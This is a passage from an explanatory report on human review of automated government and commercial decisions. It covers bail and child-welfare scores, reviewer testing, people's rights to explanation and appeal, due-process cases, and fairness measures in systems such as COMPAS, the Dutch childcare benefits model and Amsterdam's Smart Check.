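The PSA on its own would have demanded bail unnecessarily more often than the judge did, whether or not the judge had its advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues also varied how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other, up to 100 times in either direction, and the data did not clearly favour leaving the decision to the PSA at any weighting. An agency that had automated these decisions would therefore have had good reason to return them to the judge. These are interim results from one county, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

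In a second trial, in four Utah counties, judges were much harsher than the PSA. They decided from papers alone, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests. In 52.7% of the cases in which judges did not see the PSA, they demanded cash bail although it recommended release. When they saw it, the figure was 46.1%. Among defendants the PSA recommended releasing, judges demanded bail from about 72% when they saw the recommendation and 80% when they did not.

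Automation bias can hardly explain judges who reject a recommendation that often. Whether the PSA improved their decisions depends on how harmful one considers cash bail. The more harmful it seems, the more the results favour showing judges the PSA. Imai and colleagues also criticise risk scores for predicting only what a defendant will do if released. A judge needs to know whether bail would prevent an offence, and that can differ between two defendants with the same score. A judge can therefore agree with an accurate score and still make the wrong decision.

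### Call screeners who noticed

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there who screen calls about suspected child abuse see a score for the family's risk before they decide whether to open an investigation, and for a time the software miscalculated some of these scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with those they should have seen. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's permission to override it.

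Nobody had told the screeners about the fault, but they had heard the caller's allegation, which the model did not use, and they could consult the family's records. They could therefore compare the score with other evidence, while the official reviewing Ruth's case could not. They were also still doing their ordinary job, with a score added, rather than checking a machine full-time. The fault was accidental and affected only one office, but it suggests that giving reviewers their own evidence works better than telling them to be sceptical.

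### What changes with better AI

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled more than 100 experiments in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while combinations did better at creating things. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own.

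In the error model, if the system's error rate falls from 10% to 2% and the reviewer stays the same, the error rate after review falls from 11.5% to 6.3%. The public is better off, but it would be better off still without the reviewer, with an error rate of 2%. This suggests a narrower conclusion than that of Wilson and colleagues, who infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes.

Most of those experiments used AI that is now several generations old, as is the language model in the Dane County analysis. Ben-Michael and colleagues used Llama 3, released in 2024, to decide the bail cases, and its decisions required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge's did. Today's models are far more capable, so these results are poor evidence of how they would perform.

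People's susceptibility to advice may change more slowly than the models do. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), University of Washington researchers asked 528 people to screen job applicants with recommendations from simulated AI, whose racial bias they based partly on measurements of real systems. With no AI, or an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. This effect was much stronger than in the Joint Research Centre's study, but the two studies differed in how money was at stake and how the recommendations looked, so their results can't be combined into a single figure for how far people follow biased advice.

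A reviewer can also lose independence by using AI to check AI. If an official pastes a file into an assistant that runs on the same model as the system that made the recommendation, the two may make the same mistake, and he will take their agreement as confirmation. In Bauer's economic model of liability, which includes this overlap, the more the system and its checker have in common, the harder it is for a client to prove that anything went wrong.

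### Who takes the blame

When a bad decision gets through, people tend to blame whoever approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the technology's reputation, in Elish's words, "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. Federal investigators found that she was too distracted to act in time and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. She had neglected her job, but people are bad at jobs like hers, which require watching a machine that nearly always works and taking over within seconds when it doesn't.

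Australia's aged care assessors had done nothing comparable, yet the department blamed them for results that it did not let them override.

Blame also affects how people review. An official who wrongly overrides a score is personally responsible for the mistake, but if she follows a wrong score, she can say that she relied on the system. The EDPS recommends investigating why the system and its procedures allowed an error, instead of starting with the person who missed it. This should not excuse carelessness, but it would remove one reason for a careful reviewer to stay silent.

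### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American scholar of government technology, made the best-known argument against relying on reviewers in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Laws that require human oversight depend on people doing it well, and Green found little evidence that they can. The requirement also lets an agency buy a system that it could not defend on its own merits, promise that an official will check the results, and blame the official if they are bad. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's statement that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

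This argument depends partly on what agencies would do without human review as an excuse. If they would have to prove that a system was safe, the oversight rule has made things worse. But the Australian government launched Robodebt while removing officers from nearly every step, so the lack of a reviewer does not necessarily stop a bad system. And in Michigan, fraud findings that went to an investigator held up more often than those the computer made alone, though the cases may have differed from the start.

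Green's point is stronger as a criticism of how agencies justify their systems than as a reason to remove reviewers. He proposes that an agency should first show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the system before the agency could use it.

The EDPS largely agrees with him. It supports public evaluation and approval before deployment, and says that agencies should reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, instead of relying on reviewers to correct them. But it also thinks that oversight can work under four conditions, which it draws from research by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a technical means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the result, real authority to change it, and intentions that fit the role. A reviewer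 whose bonus depends on rejecting claims could meet the first three conditions and still fail the fourth.

Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) uses similar criteria. Its *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* recommends looking at a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. Cigna's doctors were presumably competent to judge medical claims, but they could not be very diligent when spending 1.2 seconds on each claim.

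### From conditions to a checklist

In May 2026 the Supervisor turned its conditions into practical questions for EU institutions. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) asks whether an institution:

- limits how many cases a reviewer handles in a shift
- records and analyses every override
- tests how well reviewers decide without the system
- lets them stop the whole system without fear of punishment
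- plants false results to see whether they notice.

The checklist is voluntary, and the EDPS says it is not a formal test of compliance.

It also says that an institution should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. Together with the error model, this leaves a fairly narrow role for reviewing every case. If the system is poor, the institution should fix it first, and if it is very good, an ordinary reviewer may do more harm than good. Review is most useful where the reviewer knows something the system doesn't, or where one kind of error is much worse than the other.

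The checklist suggests that at least two people should independently check decisions with serious effects. Whether the second reviewer reduces errors depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose both reviewers are like the one in the first example and make their mistakes independently. If either can overturn a result, they catch 51% of the errors but also wrongly overturn nearly 10% of the correct results, and the error rate rises to 13.7%. If both must agree to overturn it, they catch only 9% of the errors but overturn almost no correct results, and the rate falls to 9.3%. The checklist asks for a documented way to break ties, but either rule could satisfy that.

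### Testing reviewers before launch

An institution can comply with most of a checklist without anyone knowing whether its reviewers catch errors. Bauer observes that a regulator can see that an organisation assigned and trained a reviewer, but this is poor evidence that the reviewer can do the job. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuous, rigorous assessment of whether human control works, and warns that oversight without such assessment could even leave people worse off.

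Airport security already does something like this. Software called Threat Image Projection occasionally inserts a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray of a bag, then shows the screener whether she spotted it. This keeps her alert and measures her catch rate, the *c* in the error model.

An agency could run a similar test before launching a system. It would give its officials old cases whose correct results it had carefully established, and allow the same time per file as in practice. It would include some wrong recommendations and plenty of correct ones. Without the correct ones, an official who objected to everything would get a perfect score, and the agency could not measure her *f*. It could also hide the recommendation in a random selection of cases, as the researchers did in Dane County, to see whether it improved or worsened officials' decisions. The agency would then find out, before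 anyone had lost a benefit, whether its officials caught enough errors.

Such a test has limits. Officials who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so the agency would have to keep planting errors after the launch. Some decisions also have no agreed answer to test against. Two sensible assessors can disagree about how much help an old woman needs at home without either being clearly wrong.

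## How a person challenges an automated decision

An agency can test its reviewers on old cases whose right answers it already knows, but in a live case, often only the person affected knows that the program has made a mistake. To get it corrected, she has to learn that a program was involved, get the reasons for the decision, find the error, reach someone with the power to change the result, and get relief before she loses her home or her job. Many people never start this process, and those who do can fail at any stage.

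### Learning that a machine was involved

In the Netherlands, a man named Jason applied for social housing but was never invited to view a home. He asked for his data and found that software had excluded him at the first stage because of a mistake about his income. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026) describes a survey in which the Dutch data protection authority presented a similar story to 1,480 people. Only 36% thought an algorithm was a probable cause, compared with 39% for an applicant rejected by several large companies and 87% for targeted advertising. People who think they were rejected because of bad luck have no reason to ask how a program made the decision.

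Many people also don't know what they can ask for. In the same survey, 37% were unaware of their right to human intervention in automated decisions. The researchers also asked about a made-up right "not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed it existed. The respondents were the 15% of invited citizens' panel members who completed the questionnaire. They were probably more interested in such matters than the average resident, so awareness among residents in general may be lower.

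From 10 December 2026, Australia will require organisations to say in their privacy policies when they use software in decisions that could significantly affect people. According to Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026), the duty generally covers federal agencies and companies with a turnover above A$3 million. They must describe the kinds of personal information the software uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds it substantially and directly helps people make. The duty also applies to software that isn't AI. Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) notes that even a spreadsheet with formulas can count, so Robodebt would probably have been covered.

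But a privacy policy is the same for everyone. Ruth Adler might learn from her agency's policy that it uses bank records and software to decide whether to stop benefits, but not that a program had stopped hers the night before. Few people read such policies, and participants in the Dutch focus groups admitted accepting terms without reading them. Welfare lawyers and journalists are more likely to read them, and they would at least know what to ask about.

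The disclosure duty also has a gap. The regulator says the duty will generally cover a trained model's output unless people exercise extensive oversight and control. British employers often misjudged how much their staff contributed to decisions, and some Australian organisations will probably make the same mistake and disclose nothing.

### Getting reasons

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet (D&B), a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic behind the rating. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to say nothing more. It had told her only that it gave certain social and demographic data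 "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed showed very good credit, the opposite of the rating that led to the refusal.

An Austrian court ruled for CK in October 2019. The ruling was final, but D&B gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again, and the Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what a company has to explain.

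In February 2025, the Court ruled that a person subject to a solely automated decision can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. A company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. D&B would also have to explain why its actual rating differed from the one it had shown her.

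Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, and the Court reasoned that they can hardly do so without understanding those decisions.

The Court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

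The judgment gives people a clearer right than they had, but it does more to make explanations readable than to let people check them. The Viennese court's expert wanted D&B to disclose the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could verify what D&B told her. A short, clear explanation can be false, and CK had reason for suspicion only because D&B's two results contradicted each other. A regulator or judge can examine the formula on someone's behalf, but CK reached this point more than five years after her first final victory, and her case still had to go back to Vienna.

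The Dutch authority has since proposed more detailed standards, which it opened for comment in April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Under the draft, an organisation would give a general explanation in advance and a personal one on request. Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* says the personal explanation would cover the individual's data, the essential steps of the algorithm, and how the data led to the result. The organisation would also have to tell people about their right to human intervention, which would help the 37% who have never heard of it.

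CK's right applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will also cover many decisions that a person makes using a high-risk system's output. Even if the official had approved the program's recommendation, Ruth could still ask what part the program played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Like most of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, it will probably matter little before December 2027.

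### A refused loan

The Court's suggestion about different data describes what computer scientists call a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different for the result to change. Suppose that a lender scores applicants like this and approves those who reach 10:

Score = 0.5 × income in thousands of euros − 10 × missed payments

A woman with an income of €30,000 applies. Her credit record shows two missed payments, so she scores −5 and the lender refuses her.

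| What changes | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 − 20 = −5 | Refused |
| Her income rises to €60,000 | 30 − 20 = 10 | Approved |
| One missed payment was an error | 15 − 10 = 5 | Refused |
| Both missed payments were errors | 15 − 0 = 15 | Approved |

The lender could truthfully tell her that it would have approved her with an income of €60,000, but doubling her income is not very practical. Researchers call such advice for future applications *recourse*. If she never missed those payments, however, the lender's own formula gives her 15, which is a ground for reversing the refusal.

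The two explanations can even work against each other. If the letter mentions only her income, she may spend years trying to earn more without discovering the error in her record. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the mistake, but companies choose which explanation to give and may prefer one that does not invite a complaint.

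Huang and Grote think the bank should show Aisha her record and ask whether it is correct. This takes little effort and would catch far more errors of this kind than a clever explanation would. But it would not catch a program that misuses correct data, as Robodebt's did.

### What evidence should change the result

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision by its own standards, and find that ordinary explanations rarely provide it. Suppose a woman is refused a loan, and an explanation shows that she would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger one. That sounds absurd, and it may well mean that the model is wrong about some people like her, but it could still be right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when an applicant's common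 sense is correct, a conflict between it and a standard explanation reveals only that the model is wrong in some similar case, which is not enough to overturn the applicant's own refusal.

They identify three kinds of evidence that can be enough. The simplest is incorrect data, such as the two missed payments. To use it, a person needs to see the data and find out whether correcting it would change the result. Freiesleben and colleagues propose letting people ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions. The woman could then find out that she would need to have both missed payments corrected to change the result.

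A person can also challenge a decision with evidence that the program did not use. A student whom software accuses of cheating might produce her handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Ruth could produce the letter about her insurance payout. The program's conclusion may have been reasonable given the facts it had, but a decision should rest on all the available evidence. Recognising which evidence matters can take expertise. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan, and vegans often get too little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron, so the usual reasoning about vegans does not apply to him. To argue this, he has to know about diet, anaemia and his own disease, and realise that they are connected.

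The most unusual kind is *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models produce different decisions about the same person. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose a lender could have trained 100 models by the same process, all about equally accurate, and 60 would refuse an applicant while 40 would approve her. Whichever decision her data justify, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her, so a lender that picked one at random had at least a 40% chance of picking a wrong one.

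This shows that an arbitrary choice by the lender may have decided her case. It does not mean that she has a 40% chance of repaying, or that her refusal is 40% likely to be mistaken. The models' disagreement seems a good reason for someone to read her file, though not necessarily to approve the loan. If the lender approved everyone its models disagreed about, it would in effect be lowering its pass mark.

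Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the decision, and they base their account on the lower standard, for review. Proof that a recorded debt belongs to somebody else, together with a corrected score above the pass mark, should normally overturn the decision. Disagreement between models should get the applicant a review. If an institution demands conclusive proof before it will review a decision, she may never get access to the records that would provide it.

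### Reaching someone who can help

Even with good evidence, people have to complain to the right office. In the Dutch survey, 19% of respondents (about 281 people) said an organisation had at some point made a decision against them that it could not explain.

| What they did | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Complained to the organisation | 44% | 124 |
| Contacted the data protection authority | 5% | 14 |
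| Made no complaint | 39% | 110 |

Of those who made no complaint, 31% did not know they could, 27% did not know where or how, 20% thought the matter was not serious enough, and 18% saw no point. The question covered any decision that an organisation could not explain, so some of the decisions may have been made entirely by people, although PPC Land calls them automated. The figures show how people respond to unexplained decisions in general, and they may understate how often people give up when they do not suspect that a program was involved.

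No general figures exist for appeals against automated decisions. American health insurance, where both software and people take part in decisions, gives some idea of the problem. The research organisation KFF found that patients in private Medicare plans appealed only 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval in 2023. Insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals.

Neither figure shows how many of the other 883 refusals were wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, but Michigan reversed most of the automated fraud findings that nobody had appealed. An agency that wants to know its error rate should therefore re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those nobody disputed.

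People also rarely win alone. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) reports interviews about software that detects illegal holiday rentals, which showed that people's ability to contest a decision depends on officials and others who help them. In a separate experiment, explanations and a chance to appeal made people see the process as fairer. That perception is worth having, but an appeal can feel fair and still be bad at correcting errors. The best help may come from someone who knows both the system and the law. Huang and Grote propose caseworkers who would help people decide which questions to put to a model, much as a doctor asks about things a patient had not thought to mention.

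### Relief before the damage is done

American courts have argued for decades about whether the government must give people a hearing before cutting off their income. The US Constitution forbids the government to deprive people of property without due process of law, and property can include benefits they are legally entitled to. In 1970 the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state could stop someone's welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it refused to extend this requirement to disability benefits.

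George Eldridge's benefits had stopped after officials reviewed a questionnaire and medical reports. To decide what procedure he deserved, the Court weighed these considerations:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help
- the government's interests, including the cost of that safeguard.

The Court thought that medical reports were fairly reliable, that disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and that Eldridge could get a full hearing and back pay later. The dissent pointed out that Eldridge's family had already lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession. Back pay would not necessarily recover either.

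The case also showed that appeal statistics can mislead. The parties put the share of decisions that officials later reversed anywhere from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted. The Court concluded that such figures are rarely enough to judge whether a procedure is fair.

On this test, Ruth has a strong claim to a telephone call before her payment stops, because she has a lot to lose, an odd deposit is weak evidence of fraud, and a call costs little. Her claim to have an expert examine the program looks weaker, because the examination might cost US$50,000 and her benefit might be US$1,000 a month.

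The legal scholar Danielle Citron answered this objection in "Technological Due Process" (2008). A program applies the same mistake to everyone, so a court should not weigh the whole cost of finding it against one person's loss. If the mistake affects 5,000 people, the examination costs US$10 per person. Citron also argued that programmers can change the law without meaning to. Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 incorrect rules, which nobody had debated or announced. She proposed that systems keep an *audit trail*, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on a program's result.

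Courts later heard challenges to several systems of the kind Citron had described. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. A federal judge ordered the state to disclose the formula and barred it from cutting budgets without adequate notice. In 2015 an appeals court upheld that protection for the whole group of about 4,000 people. Experts who examined the formula after its disclosure found that its designers had discarded about two-thirds of the records as unusable. In 2016 the judge held that the tool was arbitrary and violated due process, and ordered the state to fix it. The state later agreed in a settlement to build a new system.

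In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to allocate hours of home care. Tammy Dobbs, who had cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The litigation showed that the software did not handle cerebral palsy correctly. In *Ledgerwood*, a state judge issued a permanent injunction in 2018 barring the agency from using the method until it had properly adopted it as a rule. The agency had not clearly told the public that it planned to replace the nurses' judgement with an algorithm, so the judge did not have to decide whether the algorithm was accurate or whether due process allowed it. The ruling was much closer to Citron's concern about unannounced rules than to the balance in *Mathews*.

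Houston teachers sued their school district because it could dismiss them for low scores on an estimate of how much they had improved their pupils' test results. The software company SAS kept its method for calculating the scores secret, and even the teachers' expert could not reproduce them. The district accepted that mistakes were possible but would not correct one teacher's score, partly because recalculating it could change everyone else's. In May 2017 a federal judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but let their due process claim go to trial, since they had no meaningful way to check the scores. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

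These cases show that courts can make governments disclose how a system works, pause it or abandon it, and can protect people while a case continues, as in Idaho. But the plaintiffs needed lawyers, experts and usually several years. Due process also binds only the government, so a private American lender can refuse a loan without a hearing, though credit laws generally require it to give reasons.

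### Cost, gaming and secrecy

Institutions have three serious objections to giving challengers everything they might need, the most obvious being cost. A lender may have to train many models to find out whether they disagree, pay caseworkers, and read whatever evidence applicants send in. Checking for discrimination can also be expensive, because characteristics have to be tested in combination. An employer's model might reject a woman who would have got an interview as a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would have made no difference. Checking every combination of three such characteristics takes seven tests, and checking every combination of ten takes 1,023.

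Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an institution cannot afford to support challenges, perhaps it should not automate the decision. That rule is too strict for a €10 phone contract but reasonable for a disability benefit. Some of the most useful measures are also cheap. An institution already has the person's data and can show it to her, and it can usually rerun its program once she corrects a mistake. It can save the more expensive measures for cases where someone has a lot to lose or shows a serious possibility of error.

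The risk that people will game the rules is a better reason to withhold them for a fraud system than for a credit score. If borrowers learn that missed payments count against them, they may pay on time, which is what the lender wants. If criminals learn that a program flags deposits above €5,000, they can make two smaller ones. A paper published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, accepts that agencies may have to leave such indicators out of published descriptions, but says they must be able to justify doing so. This does not justify withholding an explanation from Ruth, because she already knows about her deposit and the agency can ask her about it without revealing its threshold or what else it looks for. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are usually better placed to exploit what they learn about a model, so openness can also increase inequality.

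"What if" questions conflict with trade secrecy because enough answers can reveal the model. The loan formula in the example is so simple that anyone who knew its general form could work out its numbers from three well-chosen scores. Real models are much harder to copy, and a lender can limit the number of questions or answer only "approved" or "refused". But these limits also make it harder for an honest applicant to find a mistake.

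The Court of Justice would have a regulator or judge look at the secret and decide how much of it the person needs. In the Houston judge's view, a government that cannot give people due process while using a secret algorithm can instead stop using it for those decisions, and the company can keep its secret.

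## Unequal errors and reliance on one system

If Ruth Adler wins her appeal, she gets her benefit back, but nobody learns whether the program makes that mistake more often about people like her. To find out, the agency would have to sort thousands of decisions by group and compare the errors. People who agree on the numbers may still disagree about whether the program is fair, because several reasonable measures of fairness conflict. A rejected job applicant also has to worry that the next employer may use the same software.

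### How a program comes to err more for one group

A program that learns from past decisions can copy any bias in them. Suppose 5% of both casual and salaried workers on benefits cheat. Ruth's agency has investigated 40% of the casual workers but only 10% of the salaried ones. For every 1,000 people in each group, it has caught 20 casual workers and five salaried workers. A model trained on these records, with everyone else counted as honest, would rate casual workers as four times as risky. If the agency then investigated even more of them, next year's records would seem to confirm the model.

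Deleting the "casual worker" column would not necessarily help, because other facts, such as irregular deposits or several employers in one year, can act as *proxies* for it. Some proxies also carry information an institution has good reason to want. An employer may care about a gap in someone's work history because it wants recent experience, but illness and disability cause many such gaps. In a lawsuit against the software company Workday, a judge let a claim about this kind of proxy go ahead in June 2026, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

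Designers can also choose the wrong thing to predict. American hospitals used a program that picked patients for extra care by predicting how much each would cost. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of the patients picked from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs quite well, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

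### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and for years it used a risk model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, although citizenship was not a condition of the allowance. An official examined the applications with the highest scores, but the system did not show her the reasons for the scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

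Officials and the law caused much of the harm after that. The tax office often stopped payments while it investigated. It also read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance. A missing receipt for €200 could leave her owing €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Officials could also label a parent as deliberately or grossly at fault, which barred her from an affordable repayment plan. In one case, officials themselves chose a childminding agency as a target and stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used it.

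The Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The debts pushed some families into poverty. The entire government resigned in 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry had blamed ministers, officials, judges and parliament. Officials found some of the 35,000 parents without the model, so the figure does not measure the harm done by software. A model that ignored nationality would have sent fewer foreign parents into the process, but it would not have helped Dutch parents who were missing a receipt.

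### Counting the mistakes

To compare a fraud program's errors between groups, an auditor needs these measures:

- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of honest people whom the program flags.
- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of cheats whom it misses.
- *Precision*, or positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flagged people who really are cheats.

The result also depends on each group's *base rate*, *p*, the share of its members who cheat. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four numbers are tied together:

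FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting people. The cheats the program catches make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying that by (1 − PPV) / PPV gives the share of the group who are honest but flagged, and dividing by 1 − p gives the share of honest people who are flagged.

In this example, the program is equally precise for two groups and misses the same share of cheats in each.

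| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Cheats caught (FNR 30%) | 350 | 140 |
| People flagged (PPV 70%) | 500 | 200 |
| Honest people flagged | 150 of 500 | 60 of 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The program is four times as likely to flag an honest person in group A as an honest person in group B, though nobody designed it to do so. Group A contains more cheats, so the program flags more people there, and its mistakes fall on fewer honest people.

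The agency could get group A's false positive rate down to 7.5% in two ways. It could still catch 70% of the cheats in that group, but about 90% of its flags there would have to be right, which would take much better evidence. Or it could keep precision at 70% and catch only 17.5% of group A's cheats, while catching 70% of group B's. The conflict disappears if the two groups have the same base rate or if the program never flags an honest person.

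### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova was responding to a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending that Broward County, Florida, used when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared defendants' scores with whether they reoffended within two years of being scored. It reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

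Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the scores meant much the same for both races. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Flores and colleagues also concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that the journalists had failed to show any racial bias in COMPAS. Both sides' figures were accurate. Overall, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, so a score that was equally precise for both races was bound to have unequal error rates.

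Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the precision figures but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates.

A more basic doubt is whether new arrests, which ProPublica counted as reoffending, are a good measure of it. Police do not catch everyone who reoffends, and they may arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. If they do, some of the "correct" predictions would reflect police behavior, and equal precision would be weaker evidence of fairness than it looks.

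### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud check

Amsterdam knew this history when it began designing Smart Check in 2019. The program would select which welfare applications to investigate, as caseworkers had been doing. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and in more than half of their cases they found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often.

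The city took more precautions with Smart Check than most governments do. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official entry for Smart Check, lists a human rights assessment, training against automation bias, and a check by an employee before any full investigation. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias to compare it with the program's.

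Amsterdam's first tests of its welfare fraud model, in 2022, went badly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* uses the model's code and test results from the city to show how the model treated Dutch citizens and others.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
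| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were right (PPV) | 60.4% | 66.7% |

Foreigners fared worse by the first three measures, but by the last, a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. Foreigners were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged among all applicants, and about 70% more likely among those who had done nothing wrong.

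The city chose to equalise the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought precision had more to do with efficiency than with the effect on vulnerable groups. Others could reasonably disagree. A foreigner who had done nothing wrong would probably care most about the second row, since it gives her chance of being investigated, while a Dutch applicant under investigation could say that officials had acted on weaker evidence in his case. A city can use Chouldechova's identity to see what it gives up with each choice, but she stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

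In Amsterdam, city staff made the choice. The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, got them to drop some variables but still told them in March 2022 to end the experiment. It argued that profiling everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Elected councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. A technical team has no special authority to decide who should bear the risk of a false accusation, so the councillors should have debated that before anyone trained a model.

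To correct the bias, the data scientists reweighted the training data, giving less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made real errors and more to cases in which they had done nothing wrong. In tests on earlier applications, the model then wrongly flagged almost equal shares of non-Western and other applicants. But full-time parents, a group the city had not looked at and the model already wrongly flagged more often than others, fared even worse than before.

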